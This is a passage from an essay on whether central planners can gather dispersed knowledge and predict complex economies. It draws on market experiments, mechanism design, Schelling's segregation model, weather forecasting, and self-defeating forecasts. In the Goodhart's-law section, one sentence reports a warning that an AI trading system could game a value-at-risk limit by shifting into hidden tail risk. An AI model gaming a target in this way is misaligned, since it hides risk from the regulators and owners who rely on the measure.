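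The theorem is an argument against a planning office that collects one set of returns and then issues the plan, but not against one that asks further questions. Dobzinski and colleagues leave the schemes of Lange and Lerner out of the comparison because, they acknowledge, those schemes can essentially simulate a market. The difference comes from letting people revise their requests in response to other people's, which a public body can also do.

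But each round of communication takes time. Hurwicz observed that a command system finishes after two exchanges of information, whereas trial-and-error price adjustment may take a long time. The Mount–Reiter theorem does not count this time because it assumes an oracle that already knows the right price and only has to prove it. The theorem measures how many numbers the answer contains, but a market without an oracle must still find those numbers.

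### Markets in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether traders find the price by themselves. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, divided people at random into buyers and sellers and gave each a card that nobody else could see. A buyer's card showed the most the buyer could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's card showed the least the seller could accept. For five to ten minutes, anyone could call out a price and anyone on the other side could accept it. Smith then reopened the market with the same cards.

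In the first test, the cards allowed trades at anything from $0.75 to $3.25, and supply matched demand at $2.00. Over five periods the average price was $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03. Individual prices typically differed from $2.00 by 11.8% at first and by 3.5% at the end. Another group's average started much further from the predicted price, at $2.12 instead of $3.40, but reached $3.34 by the sixth period. In one less successful market, the average was still 7% above the predicted price in the fourth period.

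No trader in these games knew the supply or demand for the whole market, so the results support Hayek's view of how little people need to know. But Smith kept the cards the same from period to period in most of the tests, and he acknowledged that conditions in real markets are rarely so constant. The traders' success therefore shows little about how well a market keeps up with change, and Hayek had conceded that Lange's scheme could also work under steady conditions.

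The trading rules also matter. In Smith's markets, buyers and sellers both call out prices, an arrangement economists call a double auction. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that giving traders market power consistently pulled prices away from the predicted level, but telling them each other's values and costs did not.

Smith's traders each knew what the good was worth to them. In 1988 Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested whether a market can combine several people's clues about a single fact, which is closer to Hayek's dispersed knowledge. Their traders bought and sold certificates whose payout depended on which of three states had occurred. Before trading, some traders learned that one of the two false states had not occurred, and the rest learned that the other had not, so they could identify the true state only by combining their information.

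Suppose a certificate pays $1, $2 or $5 with equal chances, and the true payout is $5. Traders who have ruled out $1 expect $3.50 on average, and those who have ruled out $2 expect $3. The price can reach $5 only by rising above what any trader would have paid on their own information. Plott and Sunder found that prices came close to the fully informed level when the certificate paid every trader the same, or when traders could buy a separate certificate for each possible outcome. When there was only one kind of certificate and it paid traders differently, prices mostly did not reflect their combined information. A trader who saw a high price could not tell whether others knew something or simply stood to receive more. Unlike tin users, these traders needed to know why the price had risen.

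In 1993, Gode and Sunder asked how much of the efficiency in double auctions comes from the traders. They replaced people with computer programs that made random bids and offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The programs had no strategy and learned nothing, yet they captured close to 99% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers can accept a wider range of prices, so they tend to trade first. The finding supports the idea that a decentralised system can work without clever participants, but it also means that high efficiency in such a market is weak evidence that traders are using knowledge well. Goods that people buy only to consume are also an easy case, since laboratory markets for assets that traders can resell have produced price bubbles.

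### When people have reason to lie

Even if everyone were honest, people might have too much to report, which is the knowledge problem. They may also gain by misreporting, and free communication would not remove this incentive problem. Hurwicz formalised the incentive problem in 1972. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that a mechanism is incentive-compatible in his sense if each person does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do. He proved that in an ordinary exchange economy no such mechanism can always reach an efficient outcome and also leave everyone at least as well off as if they had not taken part.

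Buyers and sellers in a market can also have reason to misstate what a good is worth to them. Suppose a pair of boots is worth £60 to a buyer and £40 to a seller, and they agree to trade at the midpoint of the figures they state. The buyer says £45 to bring the price down and the seller says £55 to push it up, so no trade takes place and they lose a possible gain of £20. With thousands of buyers and sellers, one person's misstatement hardly moves the price, so there is little to gain from it. Maskin cites Peter Hammond's 1979 result that, in economies where every consumer is too small to affect prices, any mechanism that is both efficient and incentive-compatible must lead to the same trades as a market.

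In theory, a central institution can reproduce any incentives that a decentralised system provides by asking people for their private information and promising to do for each of them exactly what they would have done for themselves. Nobody would then gain by lying. Economists call this the revelation principle, and Segal points out that if incentives were the only concern, full reporting to the centre would always be good enough. Within this theory, the case for decentralised systems must therefore rest largely on the cost of communication. The principle also assumes that the centre keeps its promise, and Segal notes that the more people reveal, the more opportunities the centre has to exploit them.

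Giving people a reason to be honest can take extra communication. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, put the minimum for market outcomes with N people and L goods at roughly N(L − 1) + L/(N − 1) numbers. With three people and three goods, that is 7.5 numbers, compared with 6 without the incentive to be honest. With a thousand people and fifty goods, the incentive adds only about 0.05, so by this measure large markets need almost no extra communication.

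Public goods, which people share whether or not they have paid, are harder. Each person can save money by pretending to want them less. In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way to remove this temptation. Suppose a bridge costs £100 and three villagers say it is worth £50, £40 and £30 to them. The total of £120 exceeds the cost, so the village builds it. Each villager pays the cost minus what the other two reported, which comes to £30, £20 and £10. Nobody can lower their bill by understating, because it depends only on the others' figures. But the payments cover only £60 of the cost, so the other £40 must come from elsewhere.

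Later economists balanced the budget by relaxing the requirement that honesty be each person's best choice whatever others do, but their scheme works only if people cannot opt out. If participation is voluntary and everyone must agree, the chance of funding a project falls towards zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows that all could gain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests this may be why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French ones, which required unanimity. A decision that binds everyone has a clear advantage in such cases, although here villages made the decisions rather than a national government.

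### Externalities and new goods

The Mount–Reiter and Jordan theorems assume that people care only about their own consumption, so Maskin endorses Hayek's claim about information only where there are no significant externalities. The price of shoes, for example, doesn't include the losses of the families downstream from the tanneries. Tian (2001) proved in *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Lindahl Allocation Process* that for public goods, a different system has the smallest message space. In that system, each person faces a personal price for the shared good that reflects what it is worth to them. *A Unique Informationally Efficient Allocation Mechanism In Economies With Consumption Externalities* reaches a similar result for cases where one person's consumption affects others. Prices are still the shortest message, but ordinary markets don't produce these prices. A family that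 pays for clean water based on what it says the water is worth also has a reason to understate that value.

The theorems also assume that the list of goods is fixed, with a known length L, and that buyers already know how much they value each good. Albrecht, who thinks the theorems vindicate Hayek on information, regards this as the bigger gap, because an entrepreneur with a new product has no established way to describe it to a planner. Even the most efficient way to communicate about existing goods does not help anyone think of a new one. The theorems therefore support the collection claim for known goods, but not the discovery claim.

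## Emergent outcomes and how far they can be predicted

Even a planner who held all the knowledge now scattered among many people would still have to work out the combined effect of millions of choices. Premise (2) is that this becomes harder as a system grows. But some emergent outcomes are easy to predict. Boiling is emergent, since a single water molecule cannot boil, and any cook can predict roughly when a pan of water will boil. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reviews cases from physics to sociology and notes that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Premise (2) is therefore not true by definition, and whether it holds depends on the system and on what the forecaster wants to know about it.

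### Outcomes that someone has to play out

*Weak Emergence*, by the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), gives a narrower definition that does tie emergence to prediction. An outcome is weakly emergent, on this definition, if it follows from the rules that the parts obey and the conditions they face, but can be worked out only by simulating every step. One of Bedau's examples is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, in which each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of them are.

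Some patterns in the game are easy to predict. A square block of four living cells never changes, because each has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. The R pentomino, a pattern of only five living cells, spreads into many scattered pieces, and nobody knows a quick way to tell from the rules whether it will grow forever. People had to run it to find that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

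Strong emergence is the much bolder idea that a whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts at all. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that science needs it. Premise (2) doesn't depend on it either, since nobody supposes that the shoe trade does anything beyond what its shopkeepers, suppliers and customers jointly bring about.

Surprise is different again because it depends on the observer, so Bedau sets it aside in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. The fate of the R pentomino will not surprise anyone who has looked it up, but the answer still came from running the game. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, some philosophers object that Bedau's definition describes only the limits of our knowledge, not a feature of the world. Even if they are right, the definition would be enough for premise (2), which is about what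 a forecaster can work out.

Weak emergence makes prediction laborious but not impossible. Bedau accepts that even an ideal calculator would have to simulate, though it could do so far faster than we can. A planning office with such a machine would also need to know the rules people follow and the situation they start from. In a society, unlike in the Game of Life, neither is specified exactly.

### Mild preferences and separate neighbourhoods

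The economist Thomas Schelling produced the best-known social example with coins and a sheet of paper. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he placed two types of people on a board and moved anyone with too few neighbours of their own type to the nearest empty square that would satisfy them. The table shows this process on a board of sixteen squares, with six people of type A, six of type B, and dashes for empty squares. Everyone wants at least half of their neighbours, including diagonal ones, to be of their own type. If two suitable squares are equally near, the person takes the higher one.

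| Row | At the start | After six moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B B A | A A B B |
| 2 | A A – B | A A B B |
| 3 | – B A B | – A B B |
| 4 | B – A – | – A – – |

Six people are discontented at the start, and they take turns from the top row down. The B in the second square of row 1 has only one B among her four neighbours, so she moves diagonally down into the gap in row 2. The A in the top right corner, surrounded by Bs, takes the square she left. The B in the second square of row 3 finds nothing suitable nearby and crosses the board to the corner the A left. The A who lived next to her then moves into her old square.

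These four moves also satisfy the other two discontented people, who stay where they are. But they leave the B in the bottom left corner, who was content at the start, with an A as her only neighbour. She moves to the third square of row 3, which makes the A below discontented, and that A moves one square to the left. Everyone is now content, and the two types live on opposite sides of the board. The average share of like neighbours has risen from 43% to 75%, although nobody asked for more than 50%.

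Schelling's board had 13 rows, 16 columns and 138 people, of whom 43 were discontented at the start. After the moves, the average share of neighbours of the same type had risen from 53% to about 83% for one type and from 46% to about 80% for the other. The number of people with no neighbours of the other type rose from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved people in a different order, the clusters formed in different places and the separation was sharper. He concluded that the order of moves greatly affects the particular outcome but has little effect on its character. The level of demand matters more, since the separation was slight when people wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like them.

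An official might wrongly infer from a map of the final board that its residents dislike each other. Schelling warned that aggregate patterns usually reveal little about individual motives. This is a problem for any central institution that tries to infer what people want from statistics.

Schelling's model shows what could happen, but it is poor evidence of how any actual city became segregated. Schelling suggested that organised discrimination and economic sorting might both deserve more concern than individual choice. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an admiring page in an online notebook, goes further and denies that the model has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America.

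For decades people learned how the model behaves mainly by running it. Hayes (2013) noted in American Scientist how little anyone had proved about it. Some proofs have contradicted what the simulations had led people to expect. *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012) proves that if people live in a ring and want half their nearest neighbours to be like them, the clusters stay small however large the society becomes. *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* (2013), which also studies a ring, finds cases in which people who demand more neighbours like themselves almost certainly end up less segregated. On a grid, *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) shows that when people demand slightly less than half, regions of one type can grow exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood that people care about.

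With these proofs, someone who wants to know the typical size of a cluster may no longer have to play the game. The proofs also show how badly a forecaster can go wrong by applying a conclusion about one arrangement to another that looks similar. The people on the ring and the grid have much the same preferences, and only their connections differ.

### When size helps and when it hurts

*Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948), by a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had already explained why connections matter so much, starting with the example of billiards. Nineteenth-century mechanics can predict the path of one ball and, with much more effort, of two or three. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation becomes unmanageable. But with millions of balls on a huge table, some questions become easy again, such as how many balls hit a given stretch of rail each second. Weaver called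 this disorganised complexity. Each ball moves erratically, but the averages are steady and become steadier as the number of balls grows.

Insurers rely on the same reasoning. Suppose each driver has a 5% chance of an accident in a year, independently of the others. An insurer with 100 drivers expects 5 accidents, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a miss) of about 2.2, or 44% of the expected number. An insurer with a million drivers expects 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 218, or 0.4%. The percentage error shrinks with the square root of the number of drivers because the drivers' good and bad luck mostly cancels out.

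It stops shrinking if their luck is linked. An icy winter raises everyone's risk together. If p is the chance of an accident, n the number of drivers and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the total is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation for a million drivers rises from 218 to about 21,800. That is again 44% of the total, so the insurer with a million slightly correlated drivers faces the same relative uncertainty as the one with 100 independent drivers, and recruiting another million would hardly reduce it.

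Weaver attached a similar condition to his billiard table. If someone lines up the balls and sends them along parallel paths, they never hit one another and the usual averages are useless. He used the term organised complexity for problems in which many factors are interrelated, such as the price of wheat and the stabilisation of a currency. He thought neither the old mechanics nor statistics could handle these problems, but hoped science would learn to solve them within fifty years, with the help of electronic computers and teams drawn from several disciplines.

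More people can make prediction harder by adding possible connections. Ten shops form 45 pairs, and 2,000 shops form 1,999,000. But most pairs of shops have no direct effect on each other, so this count exaggerates the difficulty. McKenzie describes how large systems often contain modules whose parts interact strongly with each other but only weakly with other modules, so a forecaster can study each module almost separately. A country of isolated towns might therefore be easier to predict than one small town where everyone copies everyone else.

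Large systems also have fewer close precedents. An economy described by 20 features, each either high or low, has 1,048,576 possible states, but 80 years of quarterly records contain only 320 observations. A forecaster therefore has to judge which past cases are similar enough to learn from, and that requires a theory of which features matter.

Hayek tended to explain complexity by the number of variables a theory must contain. Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, objects that Hayek gave number too much weight, and that the connections between variables are what explain the properties of the whole. The example of the two insurers supports this objection. Both have a million customers, but one can predict its claims a hundred times more precisely than the other. Premise (2) of the report's argument is therefore too broad as stated. Growth makes a system's outcomes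 harder to derive if it also makes the parts influence one another more; otherwise, it makes many totals easier to predict.

### Predicting a pattern without its details

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) adopted Weaver's distinction and argued that where the connections between individuals matter, statistics cannot replace information about each individual. Without that information, science can make only pattern predictions, which describe the general form of an outcome but not its particulars.

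Hayek's example was a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. If an observer knew each player's attention, perceptions and the state of their heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, he could probably predict the result. Nobody can find out all of this, so the result can't be predicted scientifically. But anyone who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what sort of moves to expect. In a 1964 essay, Hayek had given Darwin's theory of evolution as perhaps the best illustration of this, since it explains how species adapt without predicting which species will appear next.

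Hayek thought economists' equations for a whole market work in the same way. They describe how every price depends on the others, and would give the actual prices if someone could fill in all the numbers. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who helped to develop them, called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could. Hayek thought a modern computer could easily calculate the prices once someone had the facts, so almost all of the difficulty would lie in collecting them.

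Scheall (2015), in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this the data problem and separates it from a theory problem, which he finds implied elsewhere in Hayek's work. A forecaster has a data problem if the model includes the right variables but nobody can supply their values, as in the ball game. A forecaster has a theory problem if the model leaves out some of the relevant variables. For example, a planning office's model of boot sales might include income, weather and stock but not school uniforms. Even with complete data on the first three, the model would give the wrong answer in a year when schools changed their uniform rules.

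Scheall places predictions on a scale from 0, for a statement that rules out nothing, to 1, for a forecast that rules out every possible event except one. A complete theory with no data falls in between, and a theory that also lacks some of its variables can predict only part of a pattern. More sensors would move a forecaster who lacks data up this scale, but they would help less with a missing variable, because someone has to realise that the variable matters before anyone measures it.

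Pattern predictions are often good enough for a central institution. A government can decide against holding rents far below the market level if it knows that doing so tends to cause shortages, without predicting which families will fail to find a flat. Rahwan (2016), in *Towards Scalable Governance*, accepts that much about societies is inherently unpredictable, but argues that interactions between individuals can also produce predictable large-scale results. He suggests that regulators should encourage the desirable ones by combining central controls, such as interest rates, with competitive markets. Hayek ended his lecture by recommending that governments behave like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for growth, instead of craftsmen, who shape every detail.

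The office planning the country's shoe production is in a worse position, because it must choose sizes, quantities and destinations, and no pattern specifies these. Premise (2) is therefore strongest as an objection to decisions that depend on such details.

Predicting only patterns also carries a risk. Hayek attributed widespread unemployment to distorted relative prices and wages, and conceded that economists could not test this theory statistically because nobody knows what the undistorted prices would be. He insisted that pattern predictions can still prove false. But a prediction that rules out little is hard to disprove, so a mistaken theory of this kind may survive for a long time, and a government may act on it as confidently as on a false forecast.

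### Short cuts through a coarser description

The physicist Stephen Wolfram goes further than Hayek, arguing that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict their behaviour in substantially fewer steps than the systems themselves take. If society is like this, even a planner with perfect data and a perfect theory could predict it only by simulating it step by step.

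Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, simple relatives of the Game of Life. In the most basic kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule determines its next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Rule 110 produces such intricate patterns that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation.

Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that scientists rarely want every detail. They looked for ways to merge groups of cells into larger cells that follow a new rule. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that merging the cells in the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original system and merging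 afterwards.

A simple rule shows what this involves. Suppose a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Now group the cells into pairs, and count a pair as black only if both its cells are black. For a pair to be black after two steps, six cells in a row must be black now: the pair itself and the pairs on either side. So the pairs follow the same rule as the cells, except that one step for the pairs covers two steps for the cells. A forecaster can ignore which cell in a mixed pair is black, because it never affects whether any pair is black later.

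Israeli and Goldenfeld found that even some irreducible automata, including rule 110, have predictable coarse descriptions. Physics depends on similar simplifications. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but people can still predict the room's temperature.

This shows that a useful prediction is sometimes possible even when nobody can predict every detail. A planner still faces two difficulties. First, the rules of a society are partly unknown. Israeli and Goldenfeld's method did not work for every automaton, even though the automata's rules were known. Second, the description that is easy to predict may leave out what the decision depends on. The planning office that saw 1,000 pairs of boots in stock and 1,000 wanted in each district had an accurate coarse description, but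 it combined adult and children's sizes.

### Running the same history eight times

Researchers can come close to rerunning a small enough market to see whether it turns out the same way, which nobody can do with a whole economy. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab with 48 songs by little-known bands. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

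The site placed some participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. It assigned the rest at random to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The first version scattered the songs over a grid, and the second listed them in order of popularity.

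A song's share of downloads varied more between the eight worlds than chance differences in taste could explain. If success had depended only on the songs and on general taste, the eight charts would have been almost the same. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in these worlds than in the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

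Quality still set limits. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. For the rest, almost any result was possible. A forecaster who knew the design could have predicted the general pattern, that seeing other people's choices would produce bigger hits, but not which songs would become hits.

A simple model shows why a larger audience does not necessarily make the winner easier to predict. Suppose two equally good songs have one download each, and each newcomer picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After 1,000 newcomers, every possible split is equally likely, from 1,000–0 to 0–1,000. If the newcomers tossed coins instead, each song would get between 469 and 531 of them about 95% of the time. When choices influence later ones, an early lead gained by chance can last indefinitely instead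 of averaging out as it would with independent choices.

Downloads in Music Lab were free and the bands had no advertising or reviews, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real market. The experiment is still unusually direct evidence for premise (2), because the worlds differed only in who happened to arrive and in what order. Better data on the songs or on general taste could not have removed that difference.

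Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for similar limits outside the laboratory in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They tried to predict how widely posts on Twitter would spread, using extensive data on the content, the users and those users' past success, but their best models explained less than half of the variation. In their simulations of a similar network, much better prediction was possible in theory, but only with almost perfect knowledge of each item's quality. Even slight errors in judging quality considerably reduced the best possible accuracy.

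In the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik et al., 2020), 160 research teams used nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 American families to predict six outcomes when the children were fifteen. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, but only about 5% in the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. These entries did little better than a simple model with four variables.

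This result is weaker evidence for premise (2) than it first appears, because it concerns individual families. An insurer can predict the total number of accidents without being able to predict individual ones. Some outcomes that look unpredictable from survey data may also be predictable from more detailed records. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) trained a model on detailed Danish registers of people's jobs, incomes and health, and the model predicted early deaths clearly better than earlier methods had.

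### Why forecasters can predict the weather

The weather is the strongest counterexample to premise (2). The atmosphere has a vast number of interacting parts and is very sensitive to small differences. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer weather simulation from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until they had nothing in common.

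Small errors in a weather forecast tend to multiply, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by about the same amount of time. Suppose the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 32 times its original size. That takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. Halving the initial error makes it last twelve days, and halving it again makes it last fourteen. In practice the gains eventually run out, because errors in the smallest details of the weather double much faster. Lorenz estimated that detailed forecasts could not reach much beyond about two weeks.

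Within that limit, central forecasters have improved steadily. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, put the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Forecasting centres also judge how much confidence to express by running many simulations from slightly different starting points. The forecast is fairly safe if the runs stay close together and less certain if they scatter.

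AI has recently sped up this progress. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind, whose AI model learns from records of past weather. During that year's hurricane season, the model was clearly better at predicting storms' paths than the Global Forecast System, the main American model based on the physics of the atmosphere.

So a central body can predict a complex system, and its predictions can improve with its tools. Weather has several features that make this possible, which most social systems share only in part. One is that the laws of physics do not change, so data on storms from the 1980s can help a model predict next week's hurricane. People's behaviour changes with new technology, so shopping records from the 1980s are a poor guide to what people would do with a smartphone.

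Satellites, balloons, aircraft and buoys also measure the atmosphere all day and all over the world. Many of the facts that matter in an economy are harder to measure because they are plans and intentions, which people may hide or may not have formed yet. Weather forecasters find out within days how wrong they were, and they have many thousands of past forecasts to learn from. A planning office that builds a shoe factory may wait years to see the result, and never learns what would have happened if it had built something else. Finally, people often change their behaviour in response to a published forecast, whereas a hurricane's path is unaffected by one.

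Weather and society therefore differ in degree, and some human behaviour is nearly as predictable as the weather. Electricity grid operators usually predict the next day's demand to within a few per cent, because meters record demand continuously, households' routines change slowly, variations in millions of small choices largely cancel out, and operators can check each forecast the next day. They have far more trouble predicting demand ten years ahead, when they must decide whether to build a power line for factories and data centres that nobody has yet decided to open.

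## Forecasts and policies that change what they predict

Premise (3) is that people react to forecasts and policies, and their reactions may change the behaviour the forecaster took for granted. For example, drivers who hear a warning of heavy traffic may stay at home, so the jam never forms. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that public predictions can defeat themselves in this way, and that accurate economic forecasts are therefore generally impossible.

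### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern illustrated the problem in a 1935 article with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover that stops once on the way. He expects Moriarty to take a faster train to Dover, so he gets off there, at the intermediate station, and escapes. If Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have gone to the intermediate station, but if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on to Dover, and so on without end.

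Suppose each man could foresee the other's choice perfectly. Holmes would change his plan if they were both going to the same station, and Moriarty would change his if they were not. One of them would always have a reason to change, so they cannot both have perfect foresight. Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision could end the chain of guesses, and that the problem got worse with more than two people, as in a market.

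He was criticising the economic theory of equilibrium, which seemed to require everyone to foresee all future prices. The economist David Glasner describes Hayek's 1937 answer in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Uneasy Money, 2017). Hayek treated correct foresight as part of the definition of equilibrium, not as an ability that brings it about. If a shopkeeper expects to sell boots at £50 and a customer expects to buy them at £50, both can be right. Holmes and Moriarty cannot both be right, because one of them wants to meet and the other does not.

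Game theory, which Morgenstern later helped to found, partly solves this problem. If each man chooses his station by tossing a coin, Holmes escapes half the time, and neither can improve his chances even if he knows the other is tossing a coin. Each can then correctly predict the odds of the other choosing either station, but not which one he will choose.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

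In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. According to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Simon studied election polls and said he had learned of the problem from Hayek. Both 1954 papers treat the outcome as a function R of the public forecast P and look for a forecast P* that comes true once published, so that R(P*) = P*. Such a forecast exists if the outcome must stay within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

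Suppose a road authority forecasts how many thousand cars will use a coast road on a public holiday, and the number that turn up is

outcome = 100 − 0.5 × forecast.

If the authority ignores drivers' reactions and forecasts 100,000 cars, only 50,000 come. An accurate forecast F, in thousands of cars, must satisfy F = 100 − 0.5F, so 1.5F = 100 and F is about 66.7. If the authority announces 66,700 cars, the forecast deters enough drivers that about 66,700 arrive.

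The same reasoning works for more complicated reactions. If the outcome must lie between 0 and 100, it cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. So if the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces.

The argument fails if the outcome jumps at some forecast. Suppose the police close a lane whenever the authority forecasts 50 or more, so that the outcome is 80 if the forecast is below 50 and 20 otherwise. No forecast is correct, because only 80 or 20 could be right, but a forecast of 80 produces 20 and a forecast of 20 produces 80. Public bodies often use thresholds like this. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors offer extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed level.

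The authority can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, 80 if the police leave the lane open and 20 if they close it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies this solution to a simplified Covid-19 example, in which officials impose social distancing only if they expect many infections, and distancing then prevents those infections. A forecaster who predicts many infections without distancing and few with it is right whatever the officials do. Conditional forecasts suit central institutions well because the institution often controls the response. They help less when thousands of drivers react directly to a forecast, because nobody can choose the drivers' reaction and so know which forecast applies.

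### What the forecaster has to know

The 1954 result shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. The road authority must know how strongly drivers react to its forecast, which depends on how many believe it. If half of them ignore it, the outcome becomes 100 − 0.25 × forecast and the correct forecast is 80. If the authority still announces 66.7, the outcome will be 83.3. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, concludes that forecasters may never learn enough to find the right figure.

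*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that when forecasts guide policy, uncertainty about the reaction can also make a biased forecast the most accurate one. Suppose the reaction is equally likely to lower the outcome by 0.25 or 0.75 for each unit of the forecast. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 64.9, which is below the average outcome of 67.6 that follows it. Forecasting slightly low reduces the average error because it provokes less of the reaction that the authority is unsure about.

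Trial and error sometimes finds the correct forecast. If the authority starts with 100 and always announces the previous outcome, its next forecasts are 50, 75, 62.5 and 68.75, which approach 66.7. But if drivers react three times as strongly, the outcome is 100 − 1.5 × forecast and the correct forecast is 40. An authority that starts at 30 then moves to 55, 17.5 and 73.75, getting further from 40 each time.

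Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the main difficulty was private prediction, meaning working out what will happen if nobody hears the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, however, Jordan (1980) modelled a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

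Drivers who avoid a predicted jam do the opposite of what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "hermits" and calls those who do the same as others "trackers". Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Suppose each will withdraw only if they expect more than 30% of the others to do so. Then a forecast that nobody will withdraw comes true if depositors believe it, and so does a forecast that everyone will. The sociologist Robert Merton called the second kind of forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. The forecaster in this case needs credibility more than knowledge. A trusted central bank that promises to lend to a bank may prevent a run that no single depositor could prevent.

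### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

People also react to policies that nobody has presented as forecasts. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data can mislead a government about a new policy, because people adapt their decisions to the policy in force. Suppose that, in percentages,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose that while people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 5% in years when inflation is 2% and 4% in years when inflation is 4%. A central bank might conclude from these records that it can keep unemployment at 4% by holding inflation at 4%. But once workers and firms expect 4% inflation, they allow for it in wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5%. To keep unemployment at 4%, the bank must raise inflation to 6%, then 8%, always two percentage points above what people expect.

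Hayek had warned in his Nobel lecture two years earlier that employment created in this way might last only while inflation kept accelerating, though his reason was different. He thought the new money drew workers into jobs that depended on new money continuing to arrive.

Lucas's critique doesn't rule out prediction. An economist who includes expectations in the model can make the pattern prediction that the 4% policy will fail, though perhaps not predict how soon. The critique also doesn't establish how far a given relationship will shift, which only evidence can settle. It is most damaging to planners who assume that a correlation between totals will hold when they base policy on it.

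In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had made the related observation, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Bank regulators, for example, have used value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, say 1%. Suppose one fund loses £10 million on 2% of days and another loses £500 million on 0.9% of days, and neither loses anything otherwise. The first fund's value-at-risk is £10 million and the second's is zero. A limit on value-at-risk therefore rewards a bank for moving from the first portfolio to the second. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, warns that an AI trading system could make the same move without intending to deceive, simply by pursuing the target it was given.

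Private firms set bad targets too. For example, a shoe chain might pay its staff by the number of pairs sold, even if customers return half of them. But that mistake affects only the one chain, while a regulator's bad target can lead every bank to take the same hidden risk.

### Discoveries that nobody can forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the future course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences that course, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. A planning office in 1900 could not have allowed for antibiotics in its hospital plans without knowing that they were possible.

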